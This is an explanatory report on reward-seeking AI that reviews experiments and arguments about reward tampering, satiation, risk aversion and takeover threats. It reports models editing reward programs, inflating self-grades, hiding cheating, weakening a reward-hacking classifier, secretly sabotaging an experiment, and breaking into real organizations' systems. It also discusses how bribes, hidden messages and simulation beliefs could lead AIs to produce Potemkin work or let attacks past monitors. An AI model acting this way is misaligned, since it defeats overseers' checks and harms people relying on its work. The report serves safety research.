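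Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI that wants a score of 1 on each task and stops caring about the score once it has it. They then trained it on 200 worked examples in which PRISM-4 lacks its score and decides to cheat. During reinforcement learning, they told the model its desire for a score was unsatisfied. Afterward, they gave it new problems and told it the desire was satisfied.

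The model cheated on about 10% of the new problems. When the researchers left out the worked examples, it cheated about 100% of the time, so the documents alone weren't enough. They also tried inoculation prompting, which means using training instructions that call cheating acceptable, like those in Anthropic's experiments. With the best general instruction, the model still cheated about half the time. An instruction that described the exact trick reduced cheating to about 0%, but developers often won't know in advance which tricks a model will find.

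These comparisons favor the spillway method, because the models in the inoculation tests had no extra training beforehand. The worked examples also used the same trick that reinforcement learning later rewarded, so the model was already cheating about 40% of the time when reinforcement learning began and had less left to learn.

It isn't clear that the model wanted a score. Even on simple problems with correct tests, it cheated when told that its desire was unsatisfied, although honest work would have earned the same score. In one published worked example, PRISM-4 writes that it would have written the correct program if it already had its score. The model may therefore have learned to cheat when told that its desire was unsatisfied and to work honestly when told that it was satisfied. The experiment used only 93 training problems, all of them flawed, and 10 new ones. It couldn't show whether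 a satisfied model would still use skills it had learned while pursuing a score.

### Making AIs prefer a small but reliable payment

A spillway motivation would make an AI's unintended aim easy to satisfy. The research organization Forethought looks for protection against AIs whose aims take vast resources to satisfy, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If such an AI valued every extra unit of resources equally and had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends that developers train AIs to value each extra unit of resources less the more they have.

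Its main example is an AI for which wealth of w dollars has the value

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

To the AI, $100 is worth 0.63, $400 is worth 0.98, and no amount is worth more than 1. It would therefore take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. If it had a 50% chance of a successful rebellion and thought people were 51% likely to pay it, an offer of about $394 would be enough to make it cooperate. The AI values $394 at slightly more than 0.98, and a 51% chance of getting it is worth about 0.50, the same as rebelling. Paid as a continuing wage, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year.

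Forethought advises paying far more than this, in case developers misjudge the AI's preferences or its trust in them. An AI 10,000 times less averse to risk would need $3.94 million in the same situation, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be worth paying for a very capable worker. An AI can also be too averse to risk. With 0.1 in place of 0.01 in the formula, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

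Forethought argues that an AI trained to want points that cost nothing, as a reward-seeker does, might want paperclips as well. Giving it points would then leave it with just as much reason to take over the world for the paperclips. Training an AI to be cautious about money or computing power might seem more complicated, but it may also limit how much the AI would risk for its other aims, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with these resources.

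People could promise to pay later for work they can't yet judge. In the same example, if the work would destroy the AI's chance of rebelling, a promise of about $633 in five years would be enough, as long as the AI thought there was a 51% chance that people would pay for good work. They might make these promises more believable by keeping a record of past payments or by setting up a charitable trust with a legal duty to carry out AIs' reasonable requests.

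Like Mallen, Forethought recognizes that an AI will still rebel if it is surer of winning than of getting paid. One reader objected that this removes any warning, because AIs would rebel only when it was too late to stop them. Forethought replied that people could pay AIs for evidence that those AIs or others were misaligned, which would also serve as a warning.

### Experiments on risk aversion in language models

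Some current models are already slightly averse to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures how much of a gamble's average value a model would give up for a guaranteed amount. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% when the stakes reached $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick were close to risk-neutral at all stakes. Forethought's example AI is far more cautious than any of these models, since it would accept about $69 instead of a 50% chance of $10 million.

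Developers can afford to train models on gambles with small sums, but a takeover is a gamble with enormous stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether caution learned in small gambles carries over to huge ones. It can carry over in several families of small open models, but not consistently enough to rely on as a safeguard.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make caution part of a model's character. They wrote first-person statements describing an AI with roughly the preferences in Forethought's formula. They put these statements in the instructions for one copy of a model and trained a second copy, without the statements, to respond as the first did. The training used open-ended situations, such as dividing a research budget, while in the main tests the model chose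 between gambles with stated odds.

All four trained models became more cautious. The two Gemma models came close to matching the copies that had the statements, while the two Qwen models improved much less. The researchers then changed the form of the tests, for example by placing the decision inside a larger piece of work. The best versions of the two Qwen models gave the intended answers 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained directly on gambles. For the Gemma models, training on gambles worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down every gamble in a set it should have accepted.

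All four models also expressed a stronger preference for immediate reward, which the researchers hadn't intended. This could make the models easier to satisfy if it reflected a shorter time horizon, but the evidence comes from their answers to written questions. The gambles were also hypothetical, so the experiments didn't test what a model would do with a real opportunity to escape human control.

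## What language models have done when they could change their own scoring

The gambles in those experiments were hypothetical, but other experiments have given language models some control over their scores. Researchers have let models edit a program that appeared to compute their reward, let them grade their own work, and told them they would get full reward whatever they did.

Tampering alone doesn't support either Cohen's prediction or Mallen's. Suppose the coding model rewrites its grading script so that every test passes. Both would expect this from a model that wanted reward and saw no easier way to get it, but they would expect different behavior afterward. An agent like Cohen's would try to keep the altered script in place. It might hide the change, resist engineers' attempts to restore the original, or gather passwords it didn't need for fixing bugs. A cheaply satisfied model would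 stop once its score was safe. It would have no reason to hide the change to protect its score in later sessions, and it would leave the script alone if developers had already guaranteed it full reward.

If engineers inspect the script before they record the score, even a model with no long-term aims, which cares only about that score, has a reason to hide what it did. Concealment therefore supports Cohen's prediction only if it would still benefit the model after the score is final.

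If a model doesn't try to seize control, that is weak evidence against Cohen, because his argument is about agents far more capable than the models in these experiments. He expects such an agent to avoid notice until people can no longer stop it. Both predictions also assume that the model wants reward, so a model that edits a script out of habit doesn't test either.

### From flattery to reward tampering

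In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic investigated whether a model that learns to exploit simple tasks might go on to tamper with its own reward. They used models trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave them a series of tasks that called for more and more dishonesty. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the series with minor changes. It has five tasks:

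1. A user describes their political views and asks a question about politics. The model earns reward by agreeing with the user. (McKee-Reid and colleagues used philosophy instead.)
2. A user asks the model to find and rate their poems, which are bad. Generous ratings earn reward.
3. A user asks whether everything on a checklist is done before an expensive training run. The model hasn't finished the items assigned to it, but it earns reward by claiming that the list is complete. A comment in the file warns that the user will double-check.
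4. The model gets the same checklist task without the warning.
5. A user asks how many training episodes the model has completed, which no file records. The same folder holds a mock copy of the program that computes the model's reward, and a test meant to detect changes to that program.

Denison and colleagues trained their models on the first four tasks and used the fifth only as a test. The models sometimes rewrote the reward program, but less than 1% of the time. Retraining them not to exploit the earlier tasks made this rarer but didn't eliminate it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for reward hacking, including reward tampering, as "weakly plausible". The label means that the evidence points toward a behavior but has serious limitations. In this case, the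 behavior was rare and nobody had confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions.

The fifth task lets a model hide its edit by interfering with the test as well. In the version that McKee-Reid and colleagues used, a model passes as soon as it gives itself a positive reward, whether or not it hides the edit, so the number of passes doesn't show how often models hid their edits. A model that did hide its edit might just have been extending a habit, because the checklist tasks had already rewarded it for deceiving a user.

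The instructions also told the model that changes to its files would persist into later training episodes. An edit could therefore raise both its current and later reward, so making one doesn't show which the model cared about. The task ended without anyone trying to repair the reward program, so it couldn't show whether the model would resist a repair.

McKee-Reid and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on the series in two ways, three times each. In the standard method, the model got one attempt at a task, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that scored well. Models trained this way never edited the reward program, and two of the three runs ended early because too few attempts succeeded. In the other method, the model saw its reward after each attempt, reflected on how to do better, and tried again. In two of the three runs, the model edited the reward program in rare cases.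 In one transcript, the model wrote that its edit "will trick the oversight into giving me a higher score".

Seeing their reward made models cheat much more, even without further training. On the fourth task, GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it cheated in 2% of sessions when it could see its reward and try again. Three models more capable than GPT-4o mini cheated in up to 97% of sessions. However, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini edited the reward program without further training.

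This experiment shows that feedback about reward can lead a model to dishonest strategies it would otherwise almost never find. It is weaker evidence that the model seeks reward. The researchers told the model when its reward was too low and asked it to improve, so a model following instructions would also try to raise its reward. In some sessions, the model also tried to finish the missing checklist items, although the instructions said it was too late. Some of what looked like cheating may have been an attempt to help.

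### Giving models control of their own grades

A more direct approach is to let a model set its own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports an experiment in which two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, graded their own answers on three kinds of task. When these grades determined the reward, the models learned to grade themselves much more generously without becoming more accurate. The effect was especially strong on summarization, where the reward came close to 1.0 while accuracy was about 0.05. When the grades didn't affect the reward, the models inflated them much less, though they could still be overconfident.

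The researchers had given the models control of the reward from the start, so the models didn't have to seize it. Training could also have strengthened a habit of writing high grades without making the models want that control. And grade inflation doesn't show whether a model would object if people took the grading away.

The researchers warn that separating grades from reward may not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating its grades. It might still do so for another purpose, such as persuading developers to deploy it.

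*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested whether limiting reward would discourage tampering, using small reinforcement learning agents rather than language models. The reward was modeled on needs such as hunger, with a cap on how much satisfaction an agent could get. In one case, the researchers calculated that the best plan was to tamper once or twice and then go on to the goal, but the trained agents did much worse than that. In four other setups, all 80 agents learned to tamper. In two of these, all 20 agents solved the task when tampering was impossible, but only 1 of 20 and 0 of 20 did when it was possible.

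Capping a reward therefore doesn't ensure that an agent will leave its reward channel alone, or return to its work once it has enough reward. But the experiment doesn't test Mallen's satiation proposal, because these agents could satisfy themselves by tampering and lost nothing by being caught.

### Following reward hints despite threats of review

An AI that cares only about its current score should be hard to deter with the threat of a later investigation. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* provides some evidence on this from a test of o3. A hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn reward, but the instructions tell the model not to give one. A late version of o3, from before safety training, followed the hint more often than an early version or the released model. It didn't do this when the hint described the number as a cost or a loss, so it wasn't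 just copying whatever stood out in the prompt.

The late version put great effort into following the hint, and even decoded one written in a programming language designed to be extremely hard to read. It sometimes followed the hint after the researchers said that doing so would be misaligned and that they didn't want it.

The researchers then added a notice giving the percentage of responses that would be checked. This had some effect, but the model still sometimes followed the hint when it was almost certain to be caught. In another version, they told the model that a person would read its reasoning if it broke the instructions, and it still sometimes followed the hint.

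One reader argued that this was much like an honest test, and that the model had shown itself to be an on-episode reward-seeker, since a schemer would probably have avoided such obvious cheating. One of the researchers disagreed, because the model often persuaded itself that nobody would really review its answer, or that its developers secretly wanted it to cheat. It also hadn't been through safety training, so it might not have expected cheating to harm it. Even a schemer could have concluded, perhaps correctly, that developers wouldn't retrain it heavily over a trivial number game.

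The researcher doubted that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, but only because it wasn't capable enough. The result is therefore slight evidence for an AI with short-term aims. It is even weaker evidence of what such an AI would do if it controlled its reward, since the model could only follow a hint.

### Telling a model that its score is guaranteed

If a model cheats to get a score, it should cheat less when it already has one. In the spillway experiment, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to cheat did so on only about 10% of new problems when researchers told it its score was guaranteed.

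The training documents had described an AI that reacts in just this way, so the model may have been imitating that description. Its reaction is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a reward-seeking AI would be easily satisfied.

The worked examples also mattered. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports that even before reinforcement learning began, a model that had seen them cheated about 0% of the time when told that its desire was satisfied. A model that had only read about the desire ended up cheating as much with a guaranteed score as without one.

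This failure doesn't refute Mallen's prediction, because that model may never have been seeking a score. Redwood Research expects some cheating to continue even when guaranteed reward works, since some of it may come from habit or from false beliefs about what developers want.

Researchers could check whether guaranteeing a score is what reduces cheating by changing a few unrelated words in the training instructions instead. If cheating fell just as much, the model would be reacting to unfamiliar instructions rather than to the guarantee. They could also offer the guarantee to a model that learned to pursue reward during ordinary training, such as the late version of o3. Mallen's trial with Claude Opus 4.6 didn't test this because it offered no score.

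### When models hid what they had done

Some models have concealed their cheating without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model had access to the correct answers and gave a deliberately worse solution to hide this, which Anthropic counts as a cover-up. The card also lists a case in which the model hid a way around its permissions. Such cover-ups occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing and involved earlier versions of the model.

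Whether the worse solution supports Cohen's prediction depends on when the model thought someone might check. If it expected a check only after its score was safe, it must have been protecting something else, such as its chances of being deployed or its future access to similar answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol also went beyond what its task allowed. Højmark and colleagues report that during METR's tests, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about a hidden test suite. The model gained extra access, but that access was useful for its current score, so this doesn't show a desire for lasting control.

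The OpenAI agents that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated in 2026 came closer to what Cohen predicts, because they worked together to tamper with their scorer and to find ways to falsify their logs. But each agent could benefit from tricks the others found, and false logs might have helped only with the current task. The case therefore shows that models can combine tampering, concealment and cooperation, but not that these agents wanted to keep control of the scorer.

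In Anthropic's November 2025 study, a model tried to weaken a classifier meant to detect reward hacking. This fits Cohen's prediction better than the other cases do, because weakening the classifier would not have raised the model's current score. But the model's motive may have been unrelated to reward.

Models may also hide things for reasons unrelated to reward. In a case study of covert sabotage, Anthropic found that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an AI experiment it objected to, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models made unauthorized changes but disclosed them. Concealment is therefore weak evidence that a model wants reward, unless researchers can also show what the model stood to gain.

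### Claude models that entered outside systems

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published an assessment of the models' behavior. In the tests, a model had to retrieve hidden text from a target computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access.

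Anthropic found that the models were reckless and kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also found that their reasoning was biased, as they discounted or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic first thought the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, but later decided it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

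The company tested this by restarting Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the rest of the session were much more likely to recognize it as real.

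An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized the target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempts at concealment, no coordination between agents, and no goals beyond the assigned task. Some of the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic has investigated the fourth case in less depth than the others, and METR is conducting an independent investigation of all four.

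The Claude models gained access to systems outside the exercise and used it to look for the hidden text. Anthropic's account contains no sign that they tried to change how anyone scored them. Their recklessness doesn't show that they were seeking reward, because finding the text would have satisfied a model that wanted to complete the exercise as well as one that wanted a high score.

The lack of concealment isn't clear evidence that a reward-seeking AI would be cheaply satisfied, either. A model that believes it is in a simulation, even if it talked itself into that belief, has little reason to hide an attack. The models also weren't always equally frank. In follow-up questioning, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when Anthropic said that no outside observer would see its answers.

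Opus 4.7's response to missing authorization is weak evidence that it cared about doing the exercise properly, because a model that wanted only a score would have no reason to care about authorization unless it thought the score depended on it. But Opus 4.7 may have thought so, since testers might reject an answer obtained by attacking the wrong company.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of these and similar incidents. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model had concluded, correctly in this case, that at least part of the situation was fake.

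Anthropic tested Claude models in another simulation, based on OpenAI's cybersecurity incident of July 2026. None of the eight ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can make it more willing to attack outside systems. It doesn't show that the model wanted reward, because the training might have taught it to break any rule that kept it from finishing a task.

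### How the results compare with the predictions

| Evidence | What happened | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training from flattery to tampering | Models rarely edited their reward program | Either prediction, if the models wanted reward |
| Models that graded themselves | They inflated their grades | Neither clearly, since training could produce this without any desire |
| Small agents with capped reward | All 80 tampered, and in two setups almost none solved the task | Capping reward isn't enough to prevent tampering |
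| o3 and reward hints | It sometimes cheated despite threats of review | Slightly favors short-term aims |
| Guaranteed score | Cheating fell to about 10%, but only with worked examples | Weakly favors cheap satisfaction |
| Mythos Preview's hidden answers | It gave up some accuracy to avoid suspicion | Either prediction |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and hidden tests | It gathered information the task didn't allow | Either prediction, since this could help its current score |
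| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | They cooperated against a scorer and falsified logs | Slightly favors seizure, unless this only served their current tasks |
| The weakened classifier | A model sabotaged a monitor with no gain to its current score | Weakly favors seizure |
| Gemini's altered experiment | It hid changes to work it objected to | Neither, since the apparent motive wasn't reward |
| Claude in outside systems | It pursued the task recklessly, with no concealment found | Neither |

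None of these experiments tested the most distinctive part of Cohen's prediction, that a model would defend its control of the reward channel. To test this, researchers would have to let a model change its scoring in a contained setting and then try to restore the original scoring. They would have to finalize the model's score before trying to restore the scoring, so that a model that cared only about its current episode would have no reason to resist.

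Mallen's prediction that a satisfied model would stop is also untested. Researchers could let the coding model secure a full score early in a session, then leave it further opportunities to gain access or hide what it had done. A satisfied model should ignore them. Researchers could also vary the guaranteed reward and the chance of getting caught, to see whether the model switches from cooperating to tampering roughly when tampering becomes the better way to get reward.

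No model in these experiments received a credible offer to set its own score and keep it. Researchers would learn the most from making this offer to a model that had learned to pursue reward without being deliberately taught to. They would also need evidence that the model believed the offer.

Researchers also haven't tested whether a model that seeks reward values it for its own sake or as a means to another goal. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking*, by the team that ran the experiments with contrasting documents, proposes using similar documents to change what a model believes about its graders' power. A schemer should stop trying to please graders who can't affect its long-term goal, while a model that values their approval for its own sake should keep trying. The team thinks current models are probably more like the second kind, but its existing results fit both.

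Changing a model's beliefs in this way can produce unexpected results. The team trained Kimi K2.5 on documents saying that if it scored too high on a test of its abilities, developers would make it unlearn those abilities. They wanted to see whether it would deliberately score badly to protect itself. Instead, the model sometimes concluded that it had already lost the abilities, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer smart enough to do well.

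## How an easily satisfied AI could still contribute to a catastrophe

Carlsmith and Mallen consider an on-episode reward-seeker safer than a schemer mainly because it has less reason to take control from people. But people could also lose control because they relied on its work or because it helped someone else take over. Neither danger requires the AI's aims to grow more ambitious during deployment, although that could happen too.

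### Work that only looks sound

Mallen calls the first danger Potemkin work, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A pure reward-seeker tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check, so it does good work when the checks are good and otherwise produces whatever will pass.

Suppose developers ask the coding model to test whether a new AI is safe to deploy, and the model's main experiment has a serious flaw. A report that admits the flaw would earn a reward of 0.7. A report that omits it would earn 1, or 0 if reviewers find the flaw. If the reviewers have a 10% chance of finding it, omitting the flaw earns 0.9 on average. The model does better by omitting it whenever that chance is below 30%. The model needn't want the new AI to escape, and it gains nothing if the developers make a bad decision.

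Redwood Research warns that work like this could give developers false confidence in their safety plans, or leave them unable to tell which plans are any good. It could also help a later, more capable AI steer a company's research in a direction nobody wanted without anyone noticing.

The danger grows as developers hand over more decisions. According to Redwood Research, one of the main strategies for handling AI risk is to let AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside threats and deciding strategy. For this to go well, the AIs must be good at that work and have no hostile plans. An on-episode reward-seeker might have no hostile plans and still do the work badly.

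### Why safety research would suffer more

If the coding model claims that a new training method makes models better at programming, developers can try the method and measure the result, so they would soon find out if the claim was false. But if it claims that a method removes a model's hidden aims, a model that had only learned to hide them better might pass the same tests as one that no longer had them. Mallen thinks AIs might be able to speed up capability research enormously, even well past the point of full automation, while their work on safety and strategy is still far too sloppy to speed up safety by a similar amount.

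In an online comment, Carlsmith questioned this kind of contrast, asking why safety research should be harder to automate than capability research if the AIs aren't scheming. He said that general pessimism about heavy reinforcement learning isn't a sufficient answer. He compared a safety task to asking an AI for a new model architecture, which people could test to see if it made training more efficient. His objection is strong for safety tasks with measurable results, such as finding flaws that researchers have planted in a program, but weaker for judging whether a company's whole safety plan will work, because the only decisive test may come too late.

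Sloppy AI work would be disastrous for developers who rely on AIs to solve the safety problem. But if people hope to slow AI development and do the research themselves, early AIs that are bad at hard-to-check work might give them more time. Mallen suggests that the abilities needed for good safety research may be the same ones that would set off very rapid AI progress. For the sloppiness to help overall, the extra time would have to outweigh the harm it did to public understanding.

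Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, is more hopeful about getting good work from AIs early. He guesses that AIs will be able to do careful safety research without learning as efficiently as people do, because they can compensate with more data and other advantages.

### Signs of this in current models

Greenblatt has observed current AIs trying to look good in ways that are easy to check while playing down problems with their work. He was using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for very difficult, wide-ranging tasks near the limit of what they could manage. Redwood Research thinks the difficulty of these tasks probably caused much of the misbehavior, since a model may only be able to appear successful at an impossible task by cheating or lying. One researcher's observations don't show how common the problem is, but safety research will include many tasks at the limit of what models can do.

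In April 2026, Redwood Research published a forecast in which AI performance depended heavily on how easily the work could be checked. By the end of the year, AIs would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks were easy and cheap to check and didn't need many new ideas. For a 90% chance, the tasks would have to be shorter, more like hours or days. Success on such tasks would be poor evidence that AIs can be trusted with research that nobody knows how to score.

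Some models admit to problems they could have hidden, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiments. But it had been asked to report such problems, and a faulty test is easier to spot than a weak argument in a research paper.

A model can also do poor work in these areas without wanting reward. It may never learn to do hard-to-check tasks well if training gives it little useful feedback on them, or it may not try very hard. Mallen expects a reward-seeker to try harder than that, because it would try to guess how someone might check its work and prepare for all the likely methods. But if graders penalize long answers and don't look closely, a short, careless answer might earn the most reward.

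### Getting better work from a reward-seeker

Developers could improve the checks, especially on safety research and near the end of training. In the example of the flawed experiment, raising the reviewers' chance of finding the flaw from 10% to 40% would make honesty the better choice. The model would still seek reward, but Mallen expects it to adapt after very little training, because it only has to learn that the scoring has changed.

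The AI might not need any training if it trusted a description of the new scoring in its instructions. Developers would have to describe the scoring honestly. Mallen doubts they could get away with lying for long, since AIs capable of speeding up AI research would probably keep learning during deployment and find out.

Developers could also score the work later, when much more capable AIs can judge it. A model that didn't care about distant results could still work toward them through a chain of forecasts. For example, each month it might predict what it would predict a month later, until developers could compare its last prediction with the real outcome. They could use the early forecasts to reward work whose results were still years away.

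Mallen doesn't want long-term measurements to provide most of a model's incentives, because gaming them could be more catastrophic. Long-term measurements might also make the model more responsive to promises from people outside the company.

Developers will probably train against the sloppy work they notice in everyday use, which could leave only the sloppiness they can't notice. Security measures don't solve the problem either, because a careless report isn't an attack. Giving the model its reward in advance might help if it also wanted to do good work, but not if it wanted only reward.

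### When someone else offers the reward

An AI that developers can easily satisfy may be just as easy for a rival to satisfy. The rival could be a person trying to seize power or a more ambitious AI. Mallen worries most about an occasional copy of a model that acquires a long-term goal and needs help from other copies. The other copies wouldn't share its goal, but it could promise them reward, perhaps through hidden messages or a shared memory that people can't read. The same promise might persuade a monitor not to report an attack.

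Suppose the coding model expects a score of 0.8 for its current task. A rival asks it to leave a security hole in its code and promises to raise the score to 1 if the rival gains control of the company's computers. Reviewers have a 5% chance of finding the hole, which would reduce the score to 0. If they don't find it and the rival fails, the model keeps its 0.8. With p as the rival's chance of success, helping is worth

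0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2p)

This is more than 0.8 once p is above about 21%. So the model might help a rival that will probably lose, because it can usually collect its ordinary reward as well.

If developers had guaranteed the model 0.99 for good behavior, the bribe wouldn't work. Even if the rival were certain to win, helping would be worth only 0.95. This is one of Mallen's reasons for favoring satiation. But it doesn't protect against a rival that also makes threats. If the rival would set the model's score to 0 for refusing, then refusing is worth 0.99 × (1 − p), and the model does better by helping once p is above about 5%. (All these numbers are illustrative, and the model has to believe both sides.)

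A rival would have trouble rewarding the coding model in advance, because the model could take the reward and then write secure code. In another essay, Redwood Research argues that reward-seekers will probably break promises that nothing forces them to keep, because they consider only what each action will cause. If the rival offered the reward afterward, the model would have to trust the rival. A winning rival would give up almost nothing by keeping its promise, but the model would have less reason to trust a rival that broke promises as readily as a reward-seeker does.

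### Rewards from the future and from simulations

Mallen considers a stranger possibility in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026). Even if the rival never contacts the AI, the AI might expect whoever holds power in the future to retroactively reward actions that helped them win. A competing nation could publicly announce such a policy, or the AI could work out for itself that a future winner might adopt one.

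In the other version, a future power could run many simulated copies of the AI in situations that look exactly like its present one, and reward the copies that helped that power win. An AI that expected this might suspect that it was one of the copies. Carlsmith has raised the possibility of an AI that works toward a takeover because it believes that a future AI that has already taken over is simulating it for this purpose.

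Suppose the coding model would get a reward of 0.9 for refusing to help a takeover and 0.5 for helping, if its situation is real. If it is in a simulation, it would get 0 for refusing and 1 for helping. It expects more reward from helping if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is above about 29%. If helping would reduce its reward in the real world by only 0.05, a chance above about 5% is enough.

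Developers have fairly tight control over the rewards they give, but they can't stop others from offering distant ones. As Redwood Research points out, a reward-seeker that responded to such offers might therefore act like a schemer even if its training had no particular flaw. It might hide its aims, undermine its developers, and let through attacks it was supposed to be monitoring for.

### Reasons to doubt that distant rewards would matter

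A strictly on-episode reward-seeker might not care about a reward that comes years later. If it wants a high score when the episode ends, later changes to that score don't matter to it. But a party that wins years later could still reward an AI that wants the final entry in the records to be high, whenever that entry is made. Cotra expected developers to create this second kind of AI by revising old rewards. A rival would have more ways to reward an AI that also cares about later episodes, as discussed in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*.

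The simulation version doesn't have this weakness. The simulated reward would arrive before the simulated episode ended, so even a very short-sighted AI could have a reason to care about it.

Training also gives reason to doubt that the AI would act on distant offers. The rewards that shaped it all came from its developers, and giving up some of them for a distant offer would have lowered its score. But a distant rival would probably avoid asking for anything that conflicted with the AI's immediate reward. For example, an AI monitor's expected score might be the same whether or not it reported a borderline case, so even a slight interest in distant rewards could decide what it did. Mallen expects distant rewards to matter most where immediate incentives are weak.

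The AI would also have to believe that the winner would reward it for its help, even though a reward given after the victory couldn't affect who won. Mallen expects winners to devote at least a little to such rewards because they would take so few resources, but calls the whole scenario quite uncertain. Possible winners would also want different things, and some of them, including the developers, might reward loyalty to the developers.

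The AI might take these possibilities most seriously when the stakes were highest. Many people and AIs would want to influence a model that guarded a company's most important systems, and a model that had often met artificial tests in training might suspect that such a dramatic situation was another test.

When Redwood Research compares the dangers of different motives, it counts AIs that work toward a takeover for either of these reasons as schemers rather than reward-seekers. This is part of why reward-seekers look safer in the comparison.

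### Protecting a reward-seeker from other people's offers

Developers could give the AI reason to think that they will probably stay in control and keep rewarding it. Falsely persuading it of this might also work, but would make it worse at giving strategic advice, so Mallen would consider doing this mainly for AIs used as monitors.

Developers could also train the AI to respond only to rewards from them. In one proposal, different people each design a reward function, and developers train a separate copy of the AI on each one, in situations that look identical. They then deploy only the copy trained on their own reward function. Simpler methods include stating the rule in the document that describes how the AI should behave, and having the AI practice refusing fake bribes.

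If the AI writes out its reasoning, developers could look for thoughts about outside rewards and reject any action that followed from them. But training against such thoughts might teach the AI to leave them out of its written reasoning and still act on them.

Some of these aims conflict with other remedies. As Redwood Research describes it, the plan for a spillway motivation needs an AI that believes its developers when they promise it reward. An AI that believed everyone's promises would be easier to bribe, so it would have to learn whose promises to trust. Rewarding long-term results could also teach an AI to care about events its developers don't control. For this reason, Redwood Research counts motives open to distant influence as hard to satisfy.

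### Which of these dangers require a reward-seeker

Potemkin work could come from almost any AI trained with imperfect checks. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases its reward on average, training can favor an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people intend. The argument is about what training strengthens, so it doesn't require the agent to want reward.

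Baum argues that training can also favor motivated reasoning, even when nobody scores the reasoning. For example, a model that convinces itself that a flaw is minor will write a more favorable safety report. If that report scores well, training reinforces both the report and the reasoning behind it. Such a model could produce Potemkin work while believing the work is sound. Better monitors would help, but Baum expects that further training would also make agents better at evading them.

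Wanting reward can improve a model's work when the checks are good. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that sees how to pass some tests by writing the answers into its code, but solves the problem properly because it expects a grader to catch the cheating. A model that cheated out of habit might not respond to the grader. Reward-seeking therefore makes work that only looks good easier to correct if developers can improve their checks, but probably harder to detect if they can't.

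Bribery only works on an AI that wants something and can weigh an offer, so an AI that acts purely out of habit can't be bribed. A schemer might also accept a deal, but it would probably want a share of power, which is a much bigger concession for a rival to make than a high score.

Distant incentives require the most specific motive, since the AI must care about rewards that arrive late or take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. Mallen says it is an open question whether models trained to seek reward would even consider who will control their reward later. He suggests that about 5% of research effort on fitness-seekers go to studying and reducing their vulnerability to manipulation, and about 30% to preventing such motives or aligning the AI in the first place.
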